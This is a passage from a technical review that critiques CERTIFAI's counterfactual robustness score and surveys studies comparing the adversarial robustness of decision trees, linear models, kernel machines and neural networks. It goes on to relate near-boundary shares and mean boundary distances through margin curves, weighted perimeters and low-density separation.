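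The choice of norm also affects the comparison. For any classifier with d features, the L1 distance to the boundary is at least the L2 distance and at most √d times as large. The two are equal when the shortest route to the boundary changes one feature, as it often does in a tree, and L1 is larger when the route changes many. L1 therefore tends to favour smooth models over trees. If the distances in the table were exact, only the Pima result would be certain to survive a change from L1 to L2. On Pima √d is 2.8, so the network's score could fall only to about 0.17 (in the same units), still well above the tree's 0.074. On Iris √d is 2, so the network's score could fall to 0.12, below the tree's 0.132. The breast cancer order could also reverse.

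### Does poor fit explain the tree's low scores?

Sharma and colleagues attribute the tree's low score on Pima to the model being too simple to capture how the classes divide, which would leave more points near its boundaries. They give no distribution of distances, so the table does not show how many points lie near each boundary. The closest thing to direct evidence is a figure that appears in the preprint but not in the published version. It plots the Iris flowers and the three models' boundaries using two of the four features. They observe that the points look closer to the tree's boundaries on average, and that the other two models have almost identical boundaries around the data. They judged this by eye from two features, while the scores use all four.

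The Iris scores cast doubt on the explanation. By accuracy, the tree fits the data as well as the other two models, yet its score is little more than half of theirs. On the breast cancer data, its score is a third lower although the accuracies are nearly equal. These accuracies are consistent with a test set of 143 samples, a quarter of the data, on which the tree labelled 137 correctly and the other two models 138 each, and one extra mistake can hardly explain the difference in scores.

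Even on Pima, the scores do not follow accuracy very closely. The support vector machine is 8 percentage points more accurate than the tree and scores five times as high. The network is another 17 points more accurate than the support vector machine, but scores only a quarter higher. If poor fit explained why points lie close to the boundary, we would expect the support vector machine's score to be nearer to the tree's.

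Neither version of the paper says how deep the trees were. A tree with two or three questions is simple, but common software by default keeps splitting until each leaf contains training points of a single class, which can produce a very complicated tree. Suppose one "at risk" patient has readings typical of people who are not at risk. A fully grown tree puts a small box around that patient, and everyone nearby is then close to a boundary. Such a tree would also do badly on new patients. Its low score would come from fitting the training data too closely, which is almost the reverse of the paper's explanation.

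### Checking the reported accuracies

The tree's 73.25% accuracy on Pima is ordinary, although the explanation treats it as unusually poor. Classifiers usually label between 70% and 80% of new Pima patients correctly, so the neural network's 98.61% is the surprising figure.

Elsewhere in the preprint, Sharma and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for a Pima network with two hidden layers of 20 units, tested on 20% of the data, or 154 patients. One mistake among 154 gives 99.35% and none gives 100%, so no single test on those patients can produce 99.6%. Three mistakes among all 768 patients would give 99.6%, which suggests the calculation may have included patients from the training set. An average over several splits could also produce it, but would not explain why the accuracy is so high.

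The result on the Adult data set, which records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, raises the same doubt. Sharma and colleagues report 99.20% accuracy on the test set for a network with four hidden layers, while good models usually reach about 85%. Training examples in the test set or a column that reveals the label could cause a gap this large. The paper does not discuss the difference.

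If the Pima network's accuracy is inflated, much of the contrast behind the explanation disappears. If the network really does label almost every patient correctly, its high robustness score is puzzling, because patients with similar readings often have different diagnoses and the boundary would have to wind between them, passing close to many. A simple check is to measure the distance from each patient to the nearest one with a different prediction. That second patient is already a counterfactual, so the boundary can be no farther away than that patient. Sharma and colleagues mention that Google's What-If Tool uses such patients as its counterfactuals, but they do not report these distances.

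Two other figures look like mistakes. The paper's table lists 32 features for the breast cancer data, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995) lists 30, plus an identity number and the diagnosis itself. The models probably did not receive the diagnosis as an input, because a tree would then have split on it first and made no mistakes. The Iris accuracy of 95.67% is also odd, since no whole number of correct answers on a test set of 150 flowers or fewer gives that percentage. It could be an average over several runs or a misprint for 96.67%, which is 29 out of 30.

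None of this shows that the distances are wrong. It does make the accuracies a weak basis for explaining them.

### The test on image networks

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether CERScore agrees with CLEVER, the gradient-based estimate from the previous section. They used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took 50 random images from each of 100 classes. For each image, they searched for a counterfactual in the class the network ranked second.

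For images they replaced the L1 distance with one based on SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. They describe SSIM as running from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical images, and define the distance as

d(x, c) = 1 / SSIM(x, c)

This distance is always at least 1, and the distance from an image to itself is 1. A CERScore of 1.08 is therefore only 0.08 above the lowest possible value.

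| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06 to 1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05 to 1.08 | 0.137 |

The two scores rank the three networks in the same order, and Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that CERScore can evaluate robustness without access to a model's internals. But three networks have only six possible orders, so two unrelated scores would agree one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, which leaves their order uncertain. CLEVER is a doubtful standard, especially for Inception-v3, because its score exceeded the size of perturbations known to change the classification for up to a quarter of that network's images.

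For a mean over 5,000 images, Inception-v3's interval of 0.08 either side implies a standard deviation of about 2.9. This is very large for distances that average 1.17 and cannot fall below 1, so a few images must lie very far from their counterfactuals. For example, 17 images at distance 50 and 4,983 at distance 1 would give this mean and interval. If Sharma and colleagues calculated the interval from the 100 class averages instead, the standard deviation of those averages would be about 0.4, still more than twice the amount by which the mean exceeds 1.

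Their calculation assumes that the distances are normally distributed, which these figures rule out. Inception-v3's lead may come from a few images, perhaps ones where the search failed to get close. The median distance would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Sharma and colleagues used the same distance with 30,000 candidates and 1,000 generations. The preprint shows ten altered digits that look nearly identical to the originals but receive different predictions, so the search can find very small changes in images with 784 pixels. ImageNet photographs have far more pixels, and the starting candidates must already belong to one particular class out of a thousand. Neither version explains how to generate these starting candidates.

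### Later uses and outside tests

Sharma and colleagues helped to turn the method into Cortex Certifai, a toolkit from CognitiveScale for tabular data. The toolkit combines robustness, fairness, explainability and a performance measure such as accuracy into one trust score, using a weighted average that the user can adjust. An independent programmer has published another version of the method on GitHub, with both the plain and the normalised robustness score. This code makes the calculation easier to repeat, but it does not reproduce the comparison between model families.

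*GeCo* (2021) compares CERTIFAI's search with a new genetic search that starts from the original input and tries changing one feature at a time before combining changes. Because CERTIFAI's code was not public, the comparison used a reimplementation. The original description was unclear about how to find the first candidates, so the reimplementation started from real data points with the desired prediction. The test covered 5,000 people from Adult and a credit data set, with a single decision tree as the classifier and the same limits on which features could change.

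The rival search found closer counterfactuals on average. On the credit data it changed 1.27 features per person, while the CERTIFAI version changed 3.15 and took several times as long. On Adult, the CERTIFAI version found no counterfactual for 2.1% of people, because the data contained no suitable starting point. These results suggest CERTIFAI's search can substantially overestimate distances in trees, although starting from random points might change this. *GeCo* reports a similar pattern for a neural network, so the error does not obviously favour one model family.

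Failed searches are a further problem for any average, because if a program leaves out the points where its search fails, the mean describes only the others. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) uses "robustness" in a different sense, for whether a counterfactual still works after someone retrains the model. But it reports the success rate and the distances separately, which would be just as useful for CERScore.

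De, Panchanan and colleagues (2022), in *ComplAI*, calculate a separate score for each class:

Robustness of class y = E[d(x, c)] over the points x in class y, where c belongs to another class

They then report the smallest of these scores and their average. Suppose one class has 90 points with a mean distance of 1, and another has 10 points with a mean distance of 0.1. CERScore would be 0.91, because most of the points belong to the large class. The average of the two class scores is 0.55, and the smallest is 0.1. The smallest score is useful when mistakes about a rare class are harmful, as in disease screening.

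ComplAI also replaces the genetic search with a faster one called NICE, which finds the nearest training point that the model labels correctly and that has a different prediction from x. It then tries combinations of feature values from the two points to find a closer counterfactual. Each feature can take only one of two values, so the distance depends heavily on the data. If a patient's glucose is 150, the boundary is at 145 and the neighbour's glucose is 100, the search can only change the value to 100, which gives a distance of 50 instead of 5. NICE can also favour counterfactuals that change few features or look plausible, so it does not always search for the nearest one.

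De and colleagues compared four model families on four classification data sets. The table gives their robustness scores as percentages, with the performance score (accuracy, F1 or a similar measure) in brackets.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales leads | 44 (91) | 30 (92) | 47 (90) | 42 (88) |
| Lung cancer | 96 (76) | 90 (87) | 100 (87) | 74 (82) |
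| Wine quality | 79 (70) | 70 (92) | 52 (88) | 84 (73) |
| Iris | 74 (93) | 69 (98) | 84 (97) | 76 (98) |

The robustness ranking changes from one data set to the next, and the neural network, which came first throughout the CERTIFAI comparison, comes last on lung cancer. The boosted trees never rank higher than third for robustness and come last on two of the four data sets. Poor fit cannot explain this, because they have the best or joint best performance on all four. In a test on medical insurance data with added noise, the support vector machine had by far the worst F1 score, 62%, but a robustness score of 88%, while logistic regression had an F1 score of 92% and a robustness score of only 3%.

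These figures should be read with some caution, since boosted trees are ensembles and NICE can badly overestimate distances. Still, they match the Iris result in the CERTIFAI comparison, which also showed that tree-based models can have low scores without fitting the data any worse than the others.

A broader benchmark by Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2024) found less difference between families. They ran four counterfactual searches on a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network across 25 data sets, and concluded that the type of model had little impact on the counterfactuals. However, some of those searches optimize for more than closeness. DiCE looks for a varied set of counterfactuals, and another favours ones that resemble typical members of the new class. Because such searches can go past the nearest boundary, they may return similar distances for two models even if one has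 a boundary much closer to the data.

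## Comparisons that use model internals

A search that uses only a model's predictions may overestimate distances more for one family of models than for another. An algorithm that uses a tree's thresholds avoids this error for trees. Three years before CERTIFAI, Kantchelian and colleagues used such an algorithm, their mixed integer program, in a comparison of seven models. Trees came last in that comparison too, although these trees fitted the data very well.

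### Seven models on the digits 2 and 6

The task was to tell handwritten twos from sixes in MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues trained the models on 11,876 images and tested them on another 1,990.

| Model | Size | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | one linear classifier | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | one linear classifier | 1.5% | exact |
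| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Maxout-style model | 30 linear classifiers per digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | upper bounds |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | | 0.25% | upper bounds |

The two logistic regressions differ only in how training penalises large weights. An L1 penalty sets many weights to zero, while an L2 penalty tends to spread the weight over many pixels. The maxout-style model scores each digit by the highest output among that digit's 30 linear classifiers and predicts the digit with the higher score.

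The five nonlinear models were practically tied, since an error of 0.20% on 1,990 images is four mistakes and 0.25% is five. Kantchelian and colleagues chose each model's settings to minimise the error on these same images, so the errors on new images would probably be a little higher. They then measured distances from 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly, so misclassified points could not affect any model's score.

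The two tree ensembles had the lowest distances under all four norms, L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The support vector machine's predictions were apparently the hardest to change, and the neural network and the maxout-style model had similar distances. Chen, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact mean L∞ distance of 0.057 for boosted trees on these digits, which is about 15 grey levels out of 255.

This agrees with CERTIFAI's ranking and addresses the concern that trees came last there only because of the L1 norm. But CERTIFAI's explanation, simplicity or poor fit, does not apply to these ensembles, so something else must have made them rank last. A thousand trees with up to 16 leaves each are not simple, and they made only five mistakes. The linear models made 30, yet their predictions were still harder to flip.

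Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear, yet their predictions are even easier to flip than those of neural networks. This counts against another common explanation, that small changes can flip a neural network's prediction because the network is nearly linear around each input, so many tiny effects add up.

### Why one linear model was more brittle than the other

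The predictions of the logistic regression with the L1 penalty were much easier to flip than those of the one with the L2 penalty, although both had the same error rate. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to large weights on a few pixels, which let a small change to those pixels change the output a lot.

The linear formula shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose two linear classifiers both give an output of 1 for an image. One has a weight of 0.5 on each of 4 pixels, and the other has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels. Both weight vectors have length 1. If every pixel can move by up to 1 in the direction needed, the boundary distances are:

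| Norm | Weight on 4 pixels | Weight on 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 10 |
| L1 | 2 | 10 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Concentrated weights make the classifier's prediction easier to flip under L0 and L1, make no difference under L2, and make it harder to flip under L∞. Concentration can therefore explain weakness only under L0 and L1. Weakness under L2 or L∞ would also require weights that were larger overall, relative to the output.

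### What the uneven measurement does to the ranking

The trees ranked last, but that result is firm only against the linear models and the maxout-style model, because the distances for the trees and for those models are exact. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues followed gradients under L1, L2 and L∞ and changed one pixel at a time under L0, and these searches can overestimate the distance. The true distances for these two models could be smaller than the trees' only if search error accounted for the whole gap. That seems unlikely because such small changes flipped the trees' predictions, but the experiment does not rule it out.

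The support vector machine's first place is less certain. Its upper bounds were larger than the maxout-style model's exact distances, but its true distances may not have been. A gradient search can also work poorly with an RBF kernel, because the kernel's values and gradients shrink far from the training points. The neural network's upper bounds were about equal to the maxout-style model's exact distances, so it was probably no more robust than that model and may have been less so.

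### Why tree training can leave thresholds close to the data

The way a tree chooses its questions offers a possible cause. Training adds one question at a time. For each group of training points that still needs dividing, the program tries every feature and every useful threshold, and keeps the split with the highest gain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, write the gain as

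Gain = s(I) − s(I_L, I_R)

where I is the group, I_L and I_R are the parts that go left and right, and s measures how mixed the classes are. A common choice for s is Gini impurity, the chance that two points drawn at random from a group belong to different classes. The gain depends on which points go to which side, and has no term for how far they are from the threshold.

Suppose one feature has the value 0.1 for every point of class A and 0.9 for every point of class B, while another has 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B. Both features separate the classes perfectly, so their gains are equal and give the program no basis for preferring the wider gap. Yet a threshold midway between the classes would be 0.4 from every point on the first feature and only 0.01 from every point on the second. If one unusual point spoiled the separation on the first feature, the program would choose the second.

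*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points on a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the line that small changes to the points can cause all of them to be misclassified. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, but those seven remain correct after any change of the same size. Ordinary training selects the horizontal split because it classifies more of the unchanged points correctly.

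The position of the threshold within a gap can also be arbitrary. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, any threshold between the two values gives the same predictions on real data. Kantchelian and colleagues note that software generally uses 0.5, but that this depends on the implementation. With a threshold of 0.99, every point with the value 1 would be 0.01 from it, and the tree's accuracy would be the same.

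Support vector machines differ because their training favors a wide margin. With an RBF kernel, however, a wide margin does not guarantee a wide gap in the original features.

### How small steps add up in an ensemble

A threshold close to a point matters only if crossing it changes the prediction. In a large ensemble, one crossing usually changes the total very little, but a small change to many features can cross many thresholds at once. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the combined effect exactly for boosted stumps, which are trees with one split each. Under L∞, every feature can move by up to ε independently of the others, so the lowest total an attacker can reach is the sum of each feature's lowest possible contribution within its range.

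Suppose an image has a total of 1, and its prediction flips when the total reaches 0. If 50 of its pixels are each 0.01 from a threshold, and each crossing lowers the total by 0.02, then moving all 50 pixels by 0.01 flips the prediction, even though no single pixel has much influence on it. This change has size 0.01 under L∞, about 0.07 under L2 and 0.5 under L1.

Under L0, however, the same change has size 50. Thresholds close to the data cannot lower an L0 distance, because it does not depend on how far each pixel moves. Yet the tree ensembles in Kantchelian and colleagues' comparison ranked last under L0 too. Those models must have had another weakness, perhaps a heavy reliance on a few pixels, as in the L1-penalised regression. Choosing the most informative feature at every split could produce this reliance, but nobody tested this on the seven models.

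### How much of this has direct evidence

The training method has no distance term, and there is some direct evidence of how this affects the model. Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary boosted trees trained on the same digits, 2 and 6, can split pixel values arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, whereas a version trained for robustness almost always splits between 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so a threshold near 0 or 1 is very close to the data. On small two-feature examples, they also show ordinary boosted models whose boundaries pass very close to the training points, and other boosted models that classify every training point correctly with boundaries well away from them. A model that fits the training data well can therefore have either large or small distances.

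Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the splitting rule for boosted trees to account for small changes in the data. The average L∞ distance needed to flip a prediction rose 2.78-fold over four data sets. But the ordinary and robust trees had different depth limits on at least one data set, so the new rule may not explain the whole rise.

The claim that close thresholds caused the ranking on the digits is still an inference, because no one measured how far each model's thresholds lay from the 100 images. There is less evidence for single trees, such as CERTIFAI's. In a master's thesis, *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, Buijs (2020) identifies three factors in a tree's robustness to changes in malicious inputs: the shortest distance between a leaf labelled malicious and the region labelled benign, how often the tree uses each feature, and how mixed the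 training data are in the benign region. Splitting rules aimed at these factors made single trees more robust under L1 but reduced accuracy by varying amounts. The gain in robustness fits the idea that ordinary splitting rules are partly responsible for trees' low robustness.

### The ranking on tabular data

MNIST is an unusual test for trees because so many of its pixels are at their minimum or maximum value. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model families on ordinary tabular data, where the older ranking only partly holds. None of them reports both exact distances for trees and distances for other families.

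In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested boosted trees, random forests and a small neural network on data about phishing websites and network intrusions. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed L∞ changes up to a limit ε. Their score is the average accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.3. Multiplying this score by 0.3 gives approximately the mean distance found, with distances capped at 0.3 and misclassified points counted as zero. The table shows the converted results.

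| Data set and model | Accuracy | ZOO search | Square Attack | Single gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, boosted trees | 98.1% | 0.294 | 0.109 | – |
| Phishing, random forest | 97.7% | 0.275 | 0.238 | – |
| Phishing, neural network | 85.7% | – | – | 0.183 |
| Intrusion, boosted trees | 97.4% | 0.266 | 0.090 | – |
| Intrusion, random forest | 96.4% | 0.242 | 0.055 | – |
| Intrusion, neural network | 77.4% | – | – | 0.208 |

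ZOO estimates the slope by changing one feature slightly and watching the output. A tree's output is constant inside each box, so the estimated slope there is zero and the search has no direction to follow. On the phishing data, ZOO found almost no flips for the boosted trees, even with many more queries. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that make the model do worse, which works much better on trees. The boosted trees appear more robust than the random forest on the phishing data when measured with ZOO, but their distance is less than half the forest's when measured with Square Attack.

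A third search, HopSkipJump, uses only the predicted class, as CERTIFAI's does. For the random forest on the intrusion data, it gave a mean of about 0.253, more than four times the figure from Square Attack. (It used 120 test points instead of 300, but that can hardly explain such a gap.)

With the best search for each model, the boosted trees score below the neural network on both data sets, as in the older ranking. The random forest scores above the network on phishing and far below it on intrusions. These scores are all upper bounds. The network's is probably loose, because Rajhans and Khawarev used only gradient attacks on it and later found that repeated steps of a better size did more damage than the single step. The network's low accuracy also lowers its mean.

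### Trees against newer tabular models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, widened the comparison to nine models. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, networks pre-trained on synthetic tables. They take a new training set as part of their input and make predictions without further training. The data cover credit applications, phishing websites and the survival of intensive-care patients.

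Djilani and colleagues ran an attack with a size limit of 0.5 instead of looking for the smallest change. They required the altered inputs to obey rules about which values can occur together, and recorded accuracy on one class, such as phishing sites. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, in per cent, for six of the nine models. STG and TabNet are neural networks designed for tabular data.

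| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

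The random forest ranks second of the nine models on the credit and phishing data but eighth on the intensive care data, where it missed half the cases even before the attack. The boosted trees rank third on credit, sixth on phishing and fifth on intensive care. The widest gap is between two neural networks, STG and TabNet, so knowing only that a model is a neural network is not enough to predict its robustness on these data.

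But the attack probably makes the trees look more robust than they are. It starts with a gradient search, then runs a genetic search on the points where the first search fails. Trees have no gradient, so only the genetic search was used on them. That search was also too short, at 100 rounds in the main comparison. On the phishing data, raising it from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models under attack. A longer search might well lower the trees' accuracy too.

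### Single trees and linear models

Few recent comparisons include a single decision tree, as CERTIFAI did. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) includes one. It introduces a model, Howso, and compares it with five standard models under adversarial attack on 27 tabular data sets. The attack may move a point only within the region spanned by its three most similar training cases. Mean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 56.4% for a decision tree and from 83.4% to 63.3% for XGBoost, but only from 79.5% to 68.4% for logistic regression.

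The single tree was about five points less accurate than XGBoost but lost only two points more under attack. Logistic regression, also less accurate than XGBoost, lost about half as much. These results suggest that poor fit is not the main cause of low robustness, since XGBoost would then have done best. Both results match the older comparison, in which well-fitted tree ensembles were easier to flip than less accurate linear models. However, the test measures accuracy instead of distances, and the region in which a point can move varies with the density of the data.

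*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ran five gradient-based attacks on logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, using 11 data sets. On the eight purely numerical data sets, logistic regression's predictions were generally the easiest to flip. The benchmark has no trees or support vector machines, so it can't settle the ranking by itself. Its attacks and data also differ too much from those in the 27-data-set test to combine the results into one ranking, with trees least robust, then linear models, then networks.

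The L2 distances in the benchmark also need care, because several of its attacks have a fixed size limit and their average distances mostly reflect that limit. The simplest of these attacks moves nearly every feature by the full amount. With 16 features and a limit of 0.3, it can move a point an L2 distance of up to 1.2, whether the boundary is 0.1 or 1 away.

Success rates can also hide differences between models when an attack succeeds nearly every time on all of them. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports an attack that uses only a model's predictions and often flips more than 95% of inputs across classical models, ensembles and transformers. It succeeded on 97.61% of attempts against a decision tree trained on forest-cover data. In such cases, only the size of the changes to the inputs could rank the models.

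### Support vector machines and their relatives

The recent tabular studies also leave out the model that came first in the older ranking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap, mainly using images. They compared kernel support vector machines and other models built from the same kernels with ordinary neural networks. On small images of clothing, handwritten Japanese characters and digits, the support vector machines generally kept more of their accuracy as ε grew.

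Yadav and colleagues used binary search over ε to find the smallest L∞ change that a strong gradient attack needed for each of 388 clothing images that every model classified correctly. On most of these images, kernel ridge regression, a kernel model trained with squared error, needed a larger change than an ordinary network did. The distances are upper bounds for both kinds of model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel models, though a separate attack without gradients showed no sign of this for the support vector machines.

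Two models with the same Gaussian (RBF) kernel differed widely in robustness, so the kernel alone does not explain the result. On the Japanese characters, with L∞ changes of up to 40/255, a support vector machine kept 16.2% accuracy, while kernel logistic regression, which has a different training objective, kept 73.4%. Kernel logistic regression was also among the least accurate models on unaltered images, so here a worse fit went with greater robustness.

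The tabular tests include no support vector machines or trees. Kernel ridge regression and a related model that learns which features matter were more robust than a neural network on phishing and bank marketing data, but less robust on the Adult income data set.

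## How points near the boundary change the score

Sharma and colleagues attributed the tree's low score to the share of data points close to its boundaries. The score is an average distance, which is related to that share, but either can rise without the other falling.

### From the near-boundary share to the mean

Let S(ε) be the near-boundary share, the fraction of points within ε of the boundary. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the plot of S(ε) against ε the margin curve. (Their robustness curve also counts points that the classifier gets wrong to begin with.) The mean boundary distance follows from the margin curve:

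mean of D = ∫ (1 − S(ε)) dε, with ε running from 0 to infinity

The mean distance equals the integral, over all ε from 0 upward, of the share of points farther than ε from the boundary. A point at distance 3 counts toward that share while ε runs from 0 to 3, so it contributes 3 divided by the number of points. The four points in the earlier example, at distances 0.5, 0.5, 5 and 5, have a mean distance of 2.75. The share is 1 until ε reaches 0.5, then one half until ε reaches 5, so the integral is also 0.5 × 1 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.75.

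We can infer little about the mean distance to the boundary from the share of points within one small distance ε. If 5% of points lie within 0.1 of the boundary, the mean must be at least 0.095, because the other 95% are farther than 0.1, but it has no upper limit.

A low mean is more informative because at most half of the points can be farther away than twice the mean. If more were, their distances alone would raise the mean above its actual value. On the Pima data, the tree's score of 0.074 means that at least half the patients lay within 0.148 of its boundary, where 1 is the typical distance between patients of the same class. The neural network's score of 0.486 means only that at least half lay within 0.972 of its boundary. We cannot tell from that score how many lay within 0.148, so we don't know whether the tree had more patients that close.

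### How density enters

For small ε, the points within ε of a smooth boundary form a thin strip that extends ε to each side. With two features, the strip's area is about 2ε times the boundary's length. The share of the data inside depends on the density ρ, which is the share of points per unit of area:

S(ε) ≈ 2ε × ∫ ρ, integrated over the boundary

If a boundary runs for 4 units where the density is 0.05 and 6 units where it is 0.01, the integral of the density along the boundary is 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26, so about 5.2% of points lie within 0.1 of the boundary. With one feature, the boundary is a set of separate cut points, and the integral is the sum of the densities at those points.

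*Adversarial Classification* (García Trillos and Murray, 2020) calls this integral a weighted perimeter. The 2ε comes from the Minkowski content, a standard measure of the size of a boundary. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) defines the Minkowski content as the limit of the strip's volume divided by 2ε as ε shrinks to zero.

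Work on adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, often has ε where this formula has 2ε. The difference comes from the labels. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove an exact identity for every ε:

error under changes smaller than ε = ordinary error + share of points labelled correctly and closer than ε to the boundary

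The identity holds for any measure of distance, and for a finite set of points as well as a smooth density. Its last term leaves out points that the classifier already gets wrong, which for small ε normally make up half of the strip. If 90% of the points along a stretch of boundary belong to class 1, the classifier correctly labels 90% of the points on the side it assigns to class 1 and 10% of those on the other side, which averages to half. The average is the same wherever the boundary runs, as long as the density of each class changes smoothly.

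The halving fails if the classes meet at a sharp edge. Bungert and Stinson give an example with one class spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. With the cut at 0, every point near it is classified correctly. Moving the cut slightly to the right halves the number of correctly classified points near it, because the points just to its left are now misclassified. The near-boundary share S(ε), which ignores labels, stays the same.

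The strip formula is reliable only when ε is small compared with the boundary's radius of curvature, the gaps between its pieces and the distance over which the density changes. As the number of features grows, ε must be much smaller. Suppose the data are spread evenly on both sides of a spherical boundary, and ε is 1% of its radius. The formula is almost exact with three features, but with 784 the strip holds about 156 times as many points as the formula predicts.

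The strip of points within ε of the boundary is 2ε wide under L2. For the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, the strip is 1.4 times as wide under L∞ and 0.8 times as wide under L1. For a boundary at right angles to one feature's axis, like a tree's split, the strip is 2ε wide under all three norms. Under L∞ or L1, a slanted boundary and a tree's boundary of the same length, in equally dense data, can therefore have different shares of points near them.

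### The older idea of cutting through sparse data

Researchers minimised this integral, or something close to it, in semi-supervised learning before they used it to study robustness. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled points show where the data are dense, which helps if class boundaries tend to run through sparse regions. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this assumption low-density separation. They treat it as equivalent to assuming that points in the same cluster usually belong to the same class, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. In their example of telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, an image exactly on the boundary would probably look like a very elongated zero, which few people write.

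A transductive support vector machine is trained to keep a wide gap between its decision boundary and the unlabelled points as well as the labelled ones. In *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005), Chapelle and Zien used gradient descent to optimise this objective.

*Learning Low-Density Separators* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2008) defines the density of a flat boundary as the integral of ρ over it, as in the strip formula, and studies two ways of finding the flat boundary with the lowest density. One picks the boundary with the fewest sample points in a strip around it, and narrows the strip as the sample grows. This amounts to minimising the near-boundary share at a small ε. The other picks the boundary with the widest empty strip, as a support vector machine does. According to *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015), only the first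 method reliably finds the lowest-density boundary when there is more than one feature.

The boundary's length matters as well as the density of the data along it. Narayanan, Belkin and Niyogi, in *On the Relation Between Low Density Separation, Spectral Clustering and Graph Cuts*, imagine two dense round clusters joined by a thin, dense thread. Cutting the thread is reasonable because the cut is short, while a very jagged cut through sparse data is not. They also prove that the integral of the density along the boundary can be estimated from a sample. Each pair of points gets a weight that falls with the distance between them, and the estimate is a scaled sum of the weights of pairs on opposite sides of the boundary. This needs only the classifier's predictions, but the guaranteed convergence is slow. With eight features, halving the parameter that sets how fast the weights fall requires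 about 260,000 times as many points.

Adversarial training has a similar effect. García Trillos and Murray show that guarding against changes of a very small size ε shifts the best possible boundary in the same way as adding ε times the weighted perimeter to the error rate. As ε grows from zero, the boundary moves towards sparser data and becomes shorter. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (2024) extends the link with boundary length to a scheme that repeats the training in many small steps.

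One of García Trillos and Murray's examples isolates the effect of the boundary's length by keeping the density of the data constant. The data have two features and fill a disc of radius 1, and a point at distance s from the centre belongs to the outer class with probability s. The boundary with the lowest error is a circle of radius 0.5. For ε = 0.05, their condition gives a smaller circle, with a radius of about 0.437. The error rises from 25% to 25.4%, and the share of points within 0.05 of the circle falls from 10% to 8.7%. The mean boundary distance rises from 0.25 to about 0.29.

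In that example, the near-boundary share and the mean lead to the same conclusion. But low density at the boundary alone doesn't make a classifier good. Pavlidis and colleagues point out that a flat boundary can have arbitrarily low density if it is far enough into the tail of the data, where it separates almost no points from the rest. They therefore keep the boundary within a set number of standard deviations of the data's mean.

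### Three classifiers on the same data

A made-up data set with one feature shows how the share and the mean can disagree. Two equally likely classes are spread evenly, one from −3 to −1 and the other from 1 to 3, so the density is 0.25 in both ranges. Classifier A has its boundary at 0, and classifier B has its boundary at 2. Classifier C also has a boundary at 0, but it assigns the interval from 2 to 2.2 to the left-hand class.

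| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Share within 0.1 of a boundary | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean boundary distance | 2.00 | 2.25 | about 1.21 |
| Mean divided by the within-class distance | 3.00 | 3.38 | 1.81 |

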